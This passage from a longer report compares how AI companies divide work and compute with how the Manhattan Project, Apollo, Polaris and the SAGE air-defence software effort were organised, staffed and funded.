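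The study also showed that little experience carried over between versions. Only a third of Vista's engineers had written code that shipped in Windows XP or Windows Server 2003. On average, 31 engineers worked on each Vista binary that had existed in an earlier version, and only two of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003.

Physical distance adds delay. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, followed about 7,200 requests for software changes in two departments of Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. In a department with sites in Britain, Germany and India, requests took five days when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when they were spread across sites. In the other department, split between the United States and Ireland, requests took seven days at one site and 18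 days across sites.

Distance had no significant effect of its own once the researchers allowed for the number of people involved, the size of the change and the number of modules it touched. Work across sites was slower mainly because it involved more people. One possible reason, from a survey in the first department, is that staff dealt with 16 colleagues at their own site and five elsewhere in an average week, and had more trouble working out whom to ask at a distant site. So dividing a project between cities slows work least when the parts are already nearly separate.

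### A model does not come apart

Much of the work on an AI model is ordinary software engineering, which programmers can divide as Parnas advised. They can't divide the model itself this way, because a training run adjusts all of its parameters together, so managers can't assign one team to write the part that does arithmetic and another to write the part that handles French.

Some models contain components that engineers call experts, but a single run usually trains them all together, and they don't correspond to subjects that a team could own. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI introduced FlexOlmo, which lets several owners of private data each train an expert separately and combine the experts afterwards. If methods like this worked at the largest scale, they would bring model-building closer to Hora's way of assembling watches from separately finished parts.

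The decisions that go into a model are also hard to separate. The arithmetic needed to train a language model is roughly

Compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. On a fixed budget, doubling the number of parameters halves the amount of text the company can afford to train on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion, for a similar amount of compute. The people who choose a model's size therefore can't settle it without the people who supply the data.

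Twenty yes-or-no choices about data, architecture and training allow more than a million combinations, and one large training run tests only one of them. Companies therefore try ideas on small models first and look for trends that continue as models grow. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Other abilities were harder to predict, so the full run still tested everyone's work together.

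Faults cross team boundaries too. In a conversation OpenAI published in 2025 about training its GPT-4.5 model, engineers recalled several problems that seemed to have separate causes. They came from one bug in a widely used piece of outside software that adds up numbers.

### How the companies share out the work

AI companies mostly divide the work by stage. A data group collects and filters text, images and code. A *pre-training* group runs the long computation in which the model learns to predict that material. A *post-training* group then uses examples, human judgements and automatic grading to train the model to follow instructions. Infrastructure engineers keep the chips running, evaluation staff measure what the model can do and where it fails, and product teams build the applications that customers use. The credits in the GPT-4 report are divided similarly, with headings for pre-training,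 vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation and deployment.

This is the division by steps that Parnas advised against, because a change in one step can force work in the others. If one group changes the way the model splits text into tokens, the data group must process its text again, the model needs a new training run, and product teams may have to recalculate prices and length limits. Companies accept this because a module can hide a decision only if the rest of the system doesn't depend on it, and nearly everything in a model depends on the data and the architecture.

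Teams can still divide some of the work on an AI model. The pre-training group can save a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint, and several post-training teams can experiment on it in parallel. Product teams can send requests to a model without knowing how it was trained, so the company can replace the model without rewriting every application. Product teams still have to test the new model, because it may answer the same request differently.

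Infrastructure is the easiest part to separate, but the other parts depend on it from hour to hour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, covers a 54-day period of training the largest model on about 16,000 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, about once every three hours, and hardware caused roughly three-quarters of these interruptions.

Meta also separated some people's work to make its test results trustworthy. A separate team prepared the pre-training data and had strong incentives to keep test questions out of it, since a model that has already seen the questions gets misleadingly high scores. Only a few researchers, none of whom were developing the model, could run the human evaluations. The report describes such organisational decisions as pivotal. They resemble information hiding, except that information hiding is meant to reduce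 how much people need to communicate.

### Who gets the compute

Skilled people are the scarce resource in most software projects, but in an AI company it may be chips, which hiring doesn't increase. If a company doubles its researchers without adding compute, each can run half as many experiments. A run that occupies 16,000 chips for 54 days also uses compute that 160 researchers could have spent on experiments with 100 chips each over the same period, so someone has to decide between them.

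Final training runs can account for a minority of what an AI developer spends on compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. By its estimate, about $5 billion of that went to research and development, and only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model in 2024, but this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. Estimating an AGI project's budget from the cost of its final training run would therefore give a result that is much too low.

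According to OpenAI's leaders, the most senior executives split the company's chips between research and products, and the chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the process "pain and suffering" in a 2025 interview. Mark Chen, the head of research, said that year that he and the chief scientist reviewed and ranked about 300 projects every month or two.

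Central ranking lets a company concentrate on its best ideas, but it depends on a few people understanding hundreds of projects well enough to compare them. It also favours work with results that show up quickly on a test. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

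Conway's law may work through compute in these companies. An idea enters a model only after somebody has tested it at a reasonable scale, so a model is likely to reflect which groups got chips. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require internal records as detailed as those Microsoft gave Nagappan and colleagues.

### What the contributor lists count

The lists of names at the end of many model reports have become long. The Llama 3 report names more than 500 people. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models has more than 3,000 authors, while DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model has about 200, including 18 core contributors. The difference in author counts doesn't show that Google needed fifteen times as many people to do the same job.

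Companies have different rules about whom to list as contributors. Meta listed anyone who had worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project, and called them core contributors if they had worked on it for at least two-thirds. Five hundred people who had each just met the lower threshold would have done as much work as 100 people who worked on it throughout. The report on DeepSeek's V3 model has separate lists for engineers, for staff who labelled data, and for business and compliance staff, and it marks people who had left.

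R1 and Gemini 2.5 also differ in what was built. R1 started from V3, so much of the work behind it belongs to an earlier report. Gemini 2.5 is a family of models that handle text, images, sound and video, and Google designs its own chips to train them. Google's first Gemini report, in 2023, described a company-wide effort and gave people roles such as lead, core contributor and programme lead. The order of names can also mislead. In the Gemini 2.5 report, the initials of the first 43 authors' first names spell out a sentence about the models thinking and replying "in a flash".

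Author lists also seldom include the contractors who write and grade training examples, or the outside engineers who built the chips, data centres and open-source software. So an author count can be much larger than the full-time staff on one model and still much smaller than the number of people the model depended on.

The number of people also depends on how much of the work is new. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people. In the conversation about it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch, and one of the engineers guessed five to ten people. By then OpenAI had the code, the tools and the knowledge that it could be done.

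## How were the atomic bomb project and Apollo organised, and what did they depend on?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, each employed more than 100,000 people at their peak. Both reached their goals in under ten years, so advocates of other large projects often cite them as models. In 2024, for example, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

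### One officer in charge

In 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium nuclei, a process that releases energy. Until 1942, committees of American scientists studied whether the process could be used to make a bomb. That year the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction and created the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first office in New York.

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes a slow start. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. Nobody could settle disputes between the scientists' committee and the Army, which made it harder to get scarce materials. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had directed the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the project. Within two days Groves had acted to acquire the site and obtained a higher priority rating. Priority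 ratings determined whose orders wartime factories filled first. In the Nuclear Museum's *Interview with Dr. James Conant*, Conant, the president of Harvard and a scientific adviser to the project, called the top rating, AAA, one of the project's turning points.

Groves answered to a committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and the government's civilian research office. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he wrote that the lines of command changed as the project grew but that authority and responsibility always stayed together. President Roosevelt approved about $500 million in December 1942, and the project eventually cost more than $2 billion. Only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Gosling calls this secrecy a blessing in disguise, because Groves could ignore ordinary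 politics as long as the White House backed him.

The Army could not design chemical plants on this scale, so Groves hired companies that could. DuPont resisted at first because it thought that nobody could mass-produce plutonium before 1945 even in the best case, and that the effort was unlikely to succeed. It then accepted the work for its costs plus one dollar, gave the government all the patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. In return it insisted on full charge of the plutonium plant. The Chicago physicists, who built the first nuclear reactor, complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary, and ended up mainly as consultants. Norris, Groves's biographer, argues that attention to a few famous scientists has obscured how much the bomb depended on industry, construction and Army administration.

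### Several routes at once

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which engineers could make in a reactor. In May 1942 the scientists had three ways of separating uranium-235 and one of making plutonium. They could not tell which would work, so they recommended developing all four. In November Groves's committee dropped one, the centrifuge, because its parts kept failing in trials, and sent the other three straight to full-scale construction.

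If three independent methods each have an even chance of success, the chance that at least one works is seven in eight. Groves applied similar reasoning to smaller choices. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago physicists a week to settle on a reactor design and told them that a wrong decision was better than none. He said that time mattered more than money, so they should pursue several designs if none stood out.

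Because the project skipped small trial plants, problems showed up in the full-size ones. At Oak Ridge, the town the Army built on the Tennessee site, one plant used magnets to separate beams of uranium atoms by weight. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors by demanding the first set of 96 tanks by 1 July. When they started it up that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut it down in December. The first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

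The rival plant forced uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch, and for a long time nobody could make a barrier that worked. Groves eventually used the methods in sequence, with the gas plant enriching the uranium slightly and the magnets completing the enrichment. None of the methods had met its original target, and he could combine them only because he had paid for all of them.

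### Secrecy between sites, openness inside one

Groves ran the atomic bomb project by *compartmentalisation*, telling people only what they needed for their own work. He wrote that each member should understand his part in the total effort, "that and nothing more". Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was an exception to compartmentalisation. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer recruited scientists who strongly opposed the practice because they had seen it hold up other war research. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official record, describes a compromise in which scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory and, in return, the Army cut it off from the outside world on a remote mesa. Oppenheimer, a civilian, took charge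 of security policy so that officers would not control what scientists told each other.

Every staff member with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend a weekly Colloquium on the laboratory's problems and progress. Anyone who went regularly would know nearly everything, so the Colloquium was the greatest security risk on the site. Oppenheimer kept it because it maintained a sense of common effort. According to the laboratory's record, it was more useful for morale than for passing on information, which staff mostly shared through smaller meetings and reports.

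Compartmentalisation between sites caused the delays that the scientists had feared. Under rules from June 1943, only three people at Los Alamos could know when the factories expected to deliver large amounts of bomb material. The estimates they received that summer were vague and contradictory, and the laboratory's governing board said it could not draw up a schedule. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit Oak Ridge until November. Parnas's advice to hide decisions that other groups do not need to know would not have justified withholding the delivery dates, because they were part of the interface between the factories and the laboratory.

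### Reorganising around implosion

The laboratory first planned to detonate plutonium in a gun that would fire one piece of it into another. In the summer of 1944, measurements confirmed that plutonium from a reactor contained too much plutonium-240, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project. This isotope would set off the chain reaction too early, and the pieces would melt before they came together. On 17 July the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun.

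The alternative was implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer's work on it had received little attention because the head of weapons engineering thought the gun was more practical. The work got more staff after the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943 and pointed out that a faster, more even squeeze would need less plutonium.

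Until then the main divisions of the laboratory had followed subjects: experimental physics, theoretical physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and weapons engineering. That summer Oppenheimer created two divisions around the implosion problem. G Division, for "gadget", was to find ways to observe an implosion and use them to learn how it behaved, according to *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the laboratory's official record. X Division worked on the explosives. Conway later recommended this kind of organisation, one that follows the communication the design needs. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, a day short of a year after giving up the gun.

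The change was probably quick partly because free discussion had already made the physicists aware of the problem, and partly because Neddermeyer had a head start on implosion. It also helped that Groves was still building uranium plants, which would have supplied material for one type of bomb even if implosion had failed.

### Hiring half a million people

Employment passed 125,000 within 22 months of the district's founding. The figures below, from the Manhattan District's own personnel history, cover contractors' employees.

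| Month | Construction | Operation and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1944 (peak) | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| July 1945 | 28,268 | 65,984 | 94,252 |
| September 1945 | 19,790 | 54,261 | 74,051 |
| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

Far more people passed through the project than worked on it at any one time. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a total of about 610,000 hires, read from a chart in the same history, with more than 560,000 departures by the end of 1946. Anyone who left and came back would be counted twice. Wellerstein estimated that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

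Between April and June 1944, 20% of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, left each month. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only 7% of a workforce would remain after a year. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, and excessive dust caused a quarter of those illnesses. Only 2% of those who resigned blamed wages, but shorter hours also reduced pay. When DuPont cut the working week from 58 hours to 48 in August 1943, against Groves's advice, many electricians and steamfitters left. After Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, fewer people left and more signed up.

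The district could replace people at this rate because it had powers that no peacetime employer has. Workers who quit while their employer still needed them could not get the certificate required for another job, which technically kept them out of work for sixty days. In June 1944 the district received the highest priority in the country for recruiting. When it was short of 190 machinists and toolmakers late that year, officials took them from other war factories over the owners' protests. The National Labor Relations Board also held back union elections at the secret sites.

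Building sites can tolerate heavy turnover because a new electrician can take over from the last one fairly quickly. Turnover was lower in the plants, at 6.6% a month for one operating company at Oak Ridge in early 1945. Los Alamos, where knowledge was hardest to replace, had at most a couple of thousand contractor employees, on Wellerstein's reading, and about 2,300 military staff by November 1945. Even with some overlap in their duties, the group that designed the bomb was a few per cent of the project.

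### Who decided how to use the bomb

The project's scientists had little influence over how their work was used. In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on atomic energy after the war. Most of its members were officials or scientists who had become administrators, while Oppenheimer and three other physicists served as its technical advisers. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning on a Japanese war factory surrounded by workers' homes.

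Ten days later a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck sent Stimson's office a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They predicted an arms race if the government did not. The four physicists replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein write to Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, gathered 70 signatures in Chicago for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public surrender terms. Groves's office held the petition until August, and Truman apparently never saw it. Oppenheimer had not let it circulate at Los Alamos.

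Scientists did not agree among themselves either. When the director of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them in July, 15% favoured whatever military use would end the war fastest, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan before full use. Even if they had agreed, they could only have sent advice up a chain of command that ended with the president, and Groves controlled one of the main channels.

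### How NASA ran Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's contractors employed about 58,000 people that year, less than a sixth of their later peak. To manage the expansion, NASA relied on *systems management*, a set of procedures that the US Air Force had developed for ballistic missiles in the 1950s (Stephen Johnson, *The Secret of Apollo*, 2002). A missile contained parts from many firms, and early ones often exploded, leaving it unclear whose part had failed. Under systems management, a central office divides the design into parts with written specifications, budgets and deadlines. It holds formal reviews at fixed points, such as before manufacturing begins, and controls every later change.

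George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's human spaceflight in 1963, recruited the Air Force general Samuel Phillips from the Minuteman missile programme to direct Apollo. NASA's centres in Houston, Huntsville and Florida had been running much of their work independently. Mueller set up the same five offices at headquarters and at each centre, for programme control, systems engineering, testing, reliability and flight operations. A testing engineer in Houston could then call counterparts in Huntsville and Washington without going through the head of a centre.

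*Configuration control* was the system for managing changes to the spacecraft. A set of approved documents defined the spacecraft's current design, and engineers who wanted to change it had to show a board how the change would affect cost, schedule, weight and other parts of the spacecraft. NASA applied this much more strictly after a fire in January 1967 killed three astronauts in a spacecraft during a launch-pad test. George Low, who then took over the spacecraft programme in Houston, recorded that his board met 90 times in the two years before the first landing, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341.

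Private firms did most of the work on Apollo. Between 80 and 90% of NASA's budget went to contractors and universities. North American Aviation built the main spacecraft and Grumman built the lander. Boeing, North American and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket. NASA remained the systems integrator and kept engineers who could check the contractors' work. Those in Huntsville had built earlier rockets in their own workshops, so they could recognise a good weld. The Defense Department later lost this kind of expertise when it cut its procurement staff.

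NASA's expertise did not guarantee that a contractor would improve. In late 1965 Phillips led a team to North American that found late work, rising costs and poor quality. The company promised to do better, but the fire happened in one of its spacecraft just over a year later. NASA then made the company replace the manager of its spacecraft programme, redesigned the hatch and removed much of the flammable material from the cabin.

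Mueller's riskiest decision was to order *all-up testing* in November 1963, with every stage of the Saturn V working on its first flight. Engineers in Huntsville had planned to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top, then add one working stage at a time, so that any failure would be easy to trace. Under that plan, all three stages would have flown together on the third flight at the earliest. Mueller argued that engineers learned nothing from a dummy stage, and that the old method could not meet the deadline.

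The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. On the second flight, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart, but NASA found the causes from flight data and ground tests. The third carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, and the sixth carried the first crew to land there. All-up testing depended on thorough ground tests of each stage beforehand. The Soviet Union flew its own Moon rocket, the N1, without firing its complete 30-engine first stage on the ground, and all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

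### What the Polaris charts were for

Managers elsewhere hoped to copy these techniques, and one of the most famous came from Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. The Navy began the programme in the mid-1950s and sent the first Polaris submarine on patrol in 1960, well ahead of the original schedule. Many people credited PERT, a planning chart that the Navy's project office introduced in 1958.

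A PERT chart shows every task and which tasks must finish before others can start. Planners give each task an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration, and calculate the expected time as

Expected time = (optimistic + 4 × likely + pessimistic) / 6

If a task could take as little as two weeks, will probably take four and could take as long as twelve, its expected time is five weeks. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines the project's expected length, so delays along it matter most.

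For *The Polaris System Development* (1972), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky interviewed people who had worked on the missile. He found that PERT had done little to speed up its development. Technical staff often ignored PERT, contractors resented it, and the office made much of its progress before the system worked properly. The main benefit was political, because the charts and computers convinced Congress and senior officials that the office was exceptionally well run, so they left the office alone and kept funding it. In explaining the missile's success, Sapolsky gave more weight to the office's skill in winning allies, competition between contractors, and technical managers who were free to change course.

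Planning charts may still be useful, since later projects have used them seriously and Sapolsky studied only one programme. But the charts also kept outsiders from interfering, as Groves's secrecy did. NASA's systems management also reassured Congress, so it is hard to tell how much it helped engineers and how much it helped raise money.

### Paying for the Moon

Apollo was the largest part of NASA's work in the 1960s. The table shows employment by NASA's contractors and NASA's total spending for years ending in June. The figures are rounded from the agency's historical data books and federal budget records.

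| Year | Contractors' staff | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 58,000 | $0.7 billion | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 116,000 | $1.3 billion | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 218,000 | $2.6 billion | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 347,000 | $4.2 billion | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 377,000 | $5.1 billion | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 360,000 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 273,000 | $5.4 billion | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 235,000 | $4.7 billion | 2.7% |
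| 1969 | 187,000 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |

NASA itself had about 36,000 employees at its peak. By the landing in July 1969, contractors had already shed half of their workers. Some of the decline was normal, because designing and building a rocket takes more people than flying it. Employment on the atomic bomb project similarly peaked while the plants were being built. But Congress was also cutting NASA's budget requests, and no later programme was large enough to take on the people who left.

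Public support for Apollo was weaker than people tend to remember. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects polls from throughout the period, in which 45 to 60% of Americans consistently thought the government spent too much on space. In the summer of 1965, one-third wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it. Over the next three and a half years, the share favouring cuts rose to 40% and the share favouring increases fell to 14%. A majority, 53%, considered Apollo worth its cost only at the time of the landing. In April 1970, a Harris poll found that 39% thought the landing was worth the money and 56% did not, according to The New Atlantis.

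Launius warns that answers to such questions depend heavily on their wording, but the pattern holds across polling firms. He concludes that the government went to the Moon for Cold War reasons and the public went along with it. Kennedy's commitment carried Apollo through its early years, and most of the money was already spent by the time enthusiasm in Congress had faded.

### What happened when the conditions lapsed

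In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina attribute the bomb's success to an unusual combination of a frightening enemy, a clear goal, science that was already in place, concentrated talent and nearly unlimited money. Apollo shared most of these conditions, and both projects also had a short deadline. Two successes can't prove that the conditions were necessary, and the Soviet Moon programme failed despite having a rival and a clear goal, so those two were not sufficient. A better test is what happened when each condition lapsed.

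**Rivalry** started both projects but was not needed to finish them. Fear of a German bomb had drawn many scientists into the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, asked to leave Los Alamos towards the end of 1944, when it became clear to him that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. No other prominent scientist left before the bombings, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, and most people on the project learned only after the war how little progress Germany had made. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued with Japan as the target. After Japan surrendered, staffing fell 42%, from 94,252 in July to 54,717 in December. By 1966 the United States had overtaken the Soviet Union in several areas of human spaceflight, and NASA's budget began to fall, but the Apollo landings still went ahead.

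Both projects had a goal that anyone could check, and this protected them until they reached it. The test explosion in New Mexico showed that the bomb worked, and television viewers could watch the Moon landing. After succeeding, neither organisation had an equally clear next step. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos went back to their universities, and Congress argued until August 1946 about who should control atomic energy. NASA hoped to build a space station and send people to Mars, but President Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle, in 1972.

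The atomic bomb project still had hard scientific problems to solve in 1942, although Martin and Halina argue that physicists had already done the hard scientific work and that mostly engineering problems remained. They are right about the basic principle, but Los Alamos's official record describes the laboratory's task as intensive research in a region that scientists had explored only in outline. Plutonium-240 nearly made the plutonium bomb unworkable. Then in September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford shut itself down a few hours after reaching power, because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. DuPont's engineers had built in about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and filling them overcame the effect. Where the science was incomplete, spare capacity and alternative routes kept the project on schedule, but both were expensive.

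Both projects could sustain that expense because they had priority access to resources. The bomb project struggled in the summer of 1942 without a high enough priority rating and sped up after Groves obtained one. Apollo received the government's top priority for materials in 1962. As its budget shrank, NASA gave up future capacity to protect the first landing. It stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in 1968, a year before the landing. In 1970 it cancelled the last three planned missions.

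Both projects could ask for these commitments more easily because their deadlines were short. Scientists came to Los Alamos on leave from their universities, DuPont had agreed to help only for the duration of the war, and workers put up with barracks and dust because they expected to go home. DuPont handed Hanford over to General Electric in September 1946. Apollo needed the approval of Congress every year, but only for the eight years between Kennedy's speech and the landing. A project with a 95% chance of surviving each annual budget has a 66% chance of lasting eight years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

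## How have the largest government software projects been staffed and run?

The atomic bomb project and Apollo mostly hired people in existing occupations, such as welders, machinists and engineers. But hardly anyone could program when the US Air Force began the first very large programming effort in the 1950s. That effort produced SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a computer network that tracked aircraft over North America and guided interceptors towards any that looked hostile. SAGE ran about a year late and stayed in service until the 1980s. In that decade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air-traffic control, set out to replace its own computers with a similarly ambitious system. It cancelled or cut back most of the project in 1994, after spending $2.6 billion.

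### Many builders and no single boss

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how to stop Soviet bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed a system in which radars sent their readings by telephone line to a direction centre in each region. A computer there turned the readings into tracks, compared them with the flight plans of friendly aircraft and displayed the tracks on about a hundred consoles. Operators decided which aircraft might be hostile, and the computer worked out where an interceptor could meet them. It had to do this in *real time*, meaning fast enough to keep up with events.

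IBM built the computers, Burroughs built the machines that processed the radar signals, and Western Electric coordinated the suppliers. Lincoln agreed to write the first version of the main program but did not want to maintain it for years. The Air Force gave the maintenance work to RAND, a research organisation in California that already made computer-generated training exercises for radar crews. RAND's air-defence staff soon outnumbered the rest of RAND, and in 1957 they began working as a separate nonprofit company, the System Development Corporation (SDC).

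Lincoln was in charge of the overall design but had no legal authority over the other organisations. One of its managers, John Jacobs, therefore set up a Systems Office that looked for problems, proposed solutions and got everyone to agree on them in what staff called "thousand-man meetings". In a foreword to Jacobs's memoir, *The SAGE Air Defense System* (1986), his colleague Robert Everett wrote that this worked because everyone wanted the problems solved and nobody else wanted responsibility for the whole system.

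MITRE's *The SAGE Story* puts SAGE's cost and staffing above the Manhattan Project's but gives no figures. SAGE engineers from Lincoln Laboratory founded MITRE in 1958. The comparison covers the whole network, including hundreds of radars, and programmers were a small part of it.

### From 100 programmers to 800

Early estimates called for about 100 programmers to work on SAGE. By 1959 SDC had more than 800 working on it, according to Baum's *The System Builders* (1981), a history of the company by one of its employees. About half worked at headquarters in Santa Monica and half at the direction centres. Wesley Melahn, who managed the programming, said the number grew because the work was new and needed a lot of modification, installation and maintenance.

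Each direction centre had its own geography, radars and weapons, so programmers had to adapt the master program to every site. The first installation took 100 programmers, the second 40, and later ones about 15. Eight programmers then stayed at each site permanently to correct errors and install new versions. SDC issued eight major revisions between 1957 and 1962, and the Air Force kept requesting changes.

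RAND had only about 25 programmers in 1955, but its SAGE manager, Melvin Kappler, estimated that they were more than a tenth of the country's talented programmers. Most other programmers worked on simple commercial jobs, so SDC decided to train novices. It advertised nationally for people with a background in mathematics or science and sent recruiting teams from city to city. Applicants took tests of mental ability and temperament, which SDC's researchers had found predicted success in programming reasonably well. SDC held 2,850 interviews for professional posts in the first half of 1959, which led to 700 offers and 500 acceptances.

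New programmers began with an eight-week IBM course on the SAGE computer. In January 1957 SDC added eight weeks on the SAGE programs, and by the middle of the year it taught the whole course. Students had six hours of lectures a day, two hours of supervised study, and homework. They were running simple programs by the end of the second week.

The novices did better than their managers expected. Jacobs recalled that Lincoln had naively thought only engineers could become expert programmers, and had turned to mathematicians, musicians and psychologists because engineers were scarce. This produced almost as many competent programmers as hiring only engineers might have done. SDC found that men and women did equally well on its courses, as did people with and without degrees, though mathematics and physical science graduates got slightly higher marks. All these people had passed entrance tests,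 so the results don't show that anyone could have done the job.

By the late 1950s, more than half of the programmers in the United States were working on SAGE, according to *Systems Management Applied to Large Computer Programs in BUIC III* (Searle, Rosove and Sydow, 1969), an SDC report on a later air-defence system.

### Why SDC's programmers left

By 1958 SDC was losing about 20% of its data-processing staff a year. Half of all programmer trainees left within four years, and only 30% remained after seven. Both trainee figures fit a steady loss of about 16% a year, which would leave about 3% of the original staff after twenty years.

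People who left SDC most often said they did so for money. SDC gave trainees good raises every six months, but it had to follow Air Force salary guidelines. By the end of their second year, many trainees could double their pay by moving to an aerospace or electronics company such as Northrop or Litton.

They also left because the work had become dull. Once they had built the system, most of the remaining work was correcting errors, modifying the program and installing it. Each programmer worked on one small function, such as the part of the program that guided a particular missile, and had little chance of moving to another. Dividing the program so finely had helped SDC to use novices, but it also gave them jobs they wanted to leave. A company survey found that leavers wanted more varied work and promotion. Some evidently found their new jobs disappointing too, because many of the experienced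 people SDC hired were former employees.

SDC did not match outside offers or try to stop other firms from recruiting its staff, whereas AI companies now bid against each other for researchers. Kappler, by then SDC's president, explained that a nonprofit company should act partly as "a university for programmers". By 1963 SDC had 4,300 employees and another 6,000 had left. The policy probably helped the American software industry, which got thousands of trained people at the Air Force's expense. It was less good for SDC, which soon had to compete with firms that employed its former staff.

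Some of the staff who left had written key programs without documenting them, so SDC required thorough documentation. This made staff easier to replace but added a great deal of work.

### A matrix that lasted about a year

SDC began with separate departments for training, programming, engineering and the production of training exercises. Kappler thought this kept the psychologists, who designed the training, too far from the programmers. In February 1958 he turned the company into a matrix organisation by adding three project offices, for SAGE programming, training and special projects, which drew their staff from the departments.

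Project managers and department heads immediately began arguing about estimates, budgets, priorities and who would work on what. The project managers were responsible for budgets and schedules but had no authority over the people doing the work. The disputes grew worse as the number of projects rose. In the spring of 1959 Kappler abolished the project offices and gave each of the two main programmes a general manager, to whom the relevant departments reported directly. Four new directorates looked after research and career guidance in each discipline.

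SDC had two very large programmes for one customer and could give each its own staff, so it probably had more to lose from the arguments than to gain from sharing specialists. But the single line of command also tied most of the company's people to programmes that the Air Force might cancel.

### Nine steps and $55 an instruction

Herbert Benington, who helped to run the programming at Lincoln, described the production method at a Navy symposium in 1956. The paper, Benington's *Production of Large Computer Programs*, reappeared in 1983 with a foreword in which Benington looked back on the project. The method had nine steps:

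1. Engineers and users agree on an *operational plan* for the whole system.
2. *Operational specifications* define what the system does with each input, without saying how.
3. *Program specifications* divide the program into parts and allocate time and memory on the computer.
4. *Coding specifications* define exactly what each part does with its data.
5. Programmers write the code.
6. They test each part alone against its specification, in a simulated environment.
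7. They assemble the parts gradually, testing first with simulated inputs and then with live ones.
8. They run the complete program at a working site, which Benington called shakedown.
9. They evaluate the system in operation.

Benington estimated the effort for a program of 100,000 instructions at 130 person-years, with 70 for specifications, 10 for writing code and 50 for testing. He left the operational plan, the shakedown and the evaluation out of the estimate. He then doubled the labour for management and supporting programs, and added the cost of computer time:

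130 × 2 × $15,000 + 3,000 hours × $500 = $5.4 million

Benington rounded this up to $5.5 million, or $55 per instruction. Others at the symposium hoped to produce instructions for less than a dollar each, and he recalled that the audience was "somewhat chilled". Writing code made up only 8% of the estimated labour.

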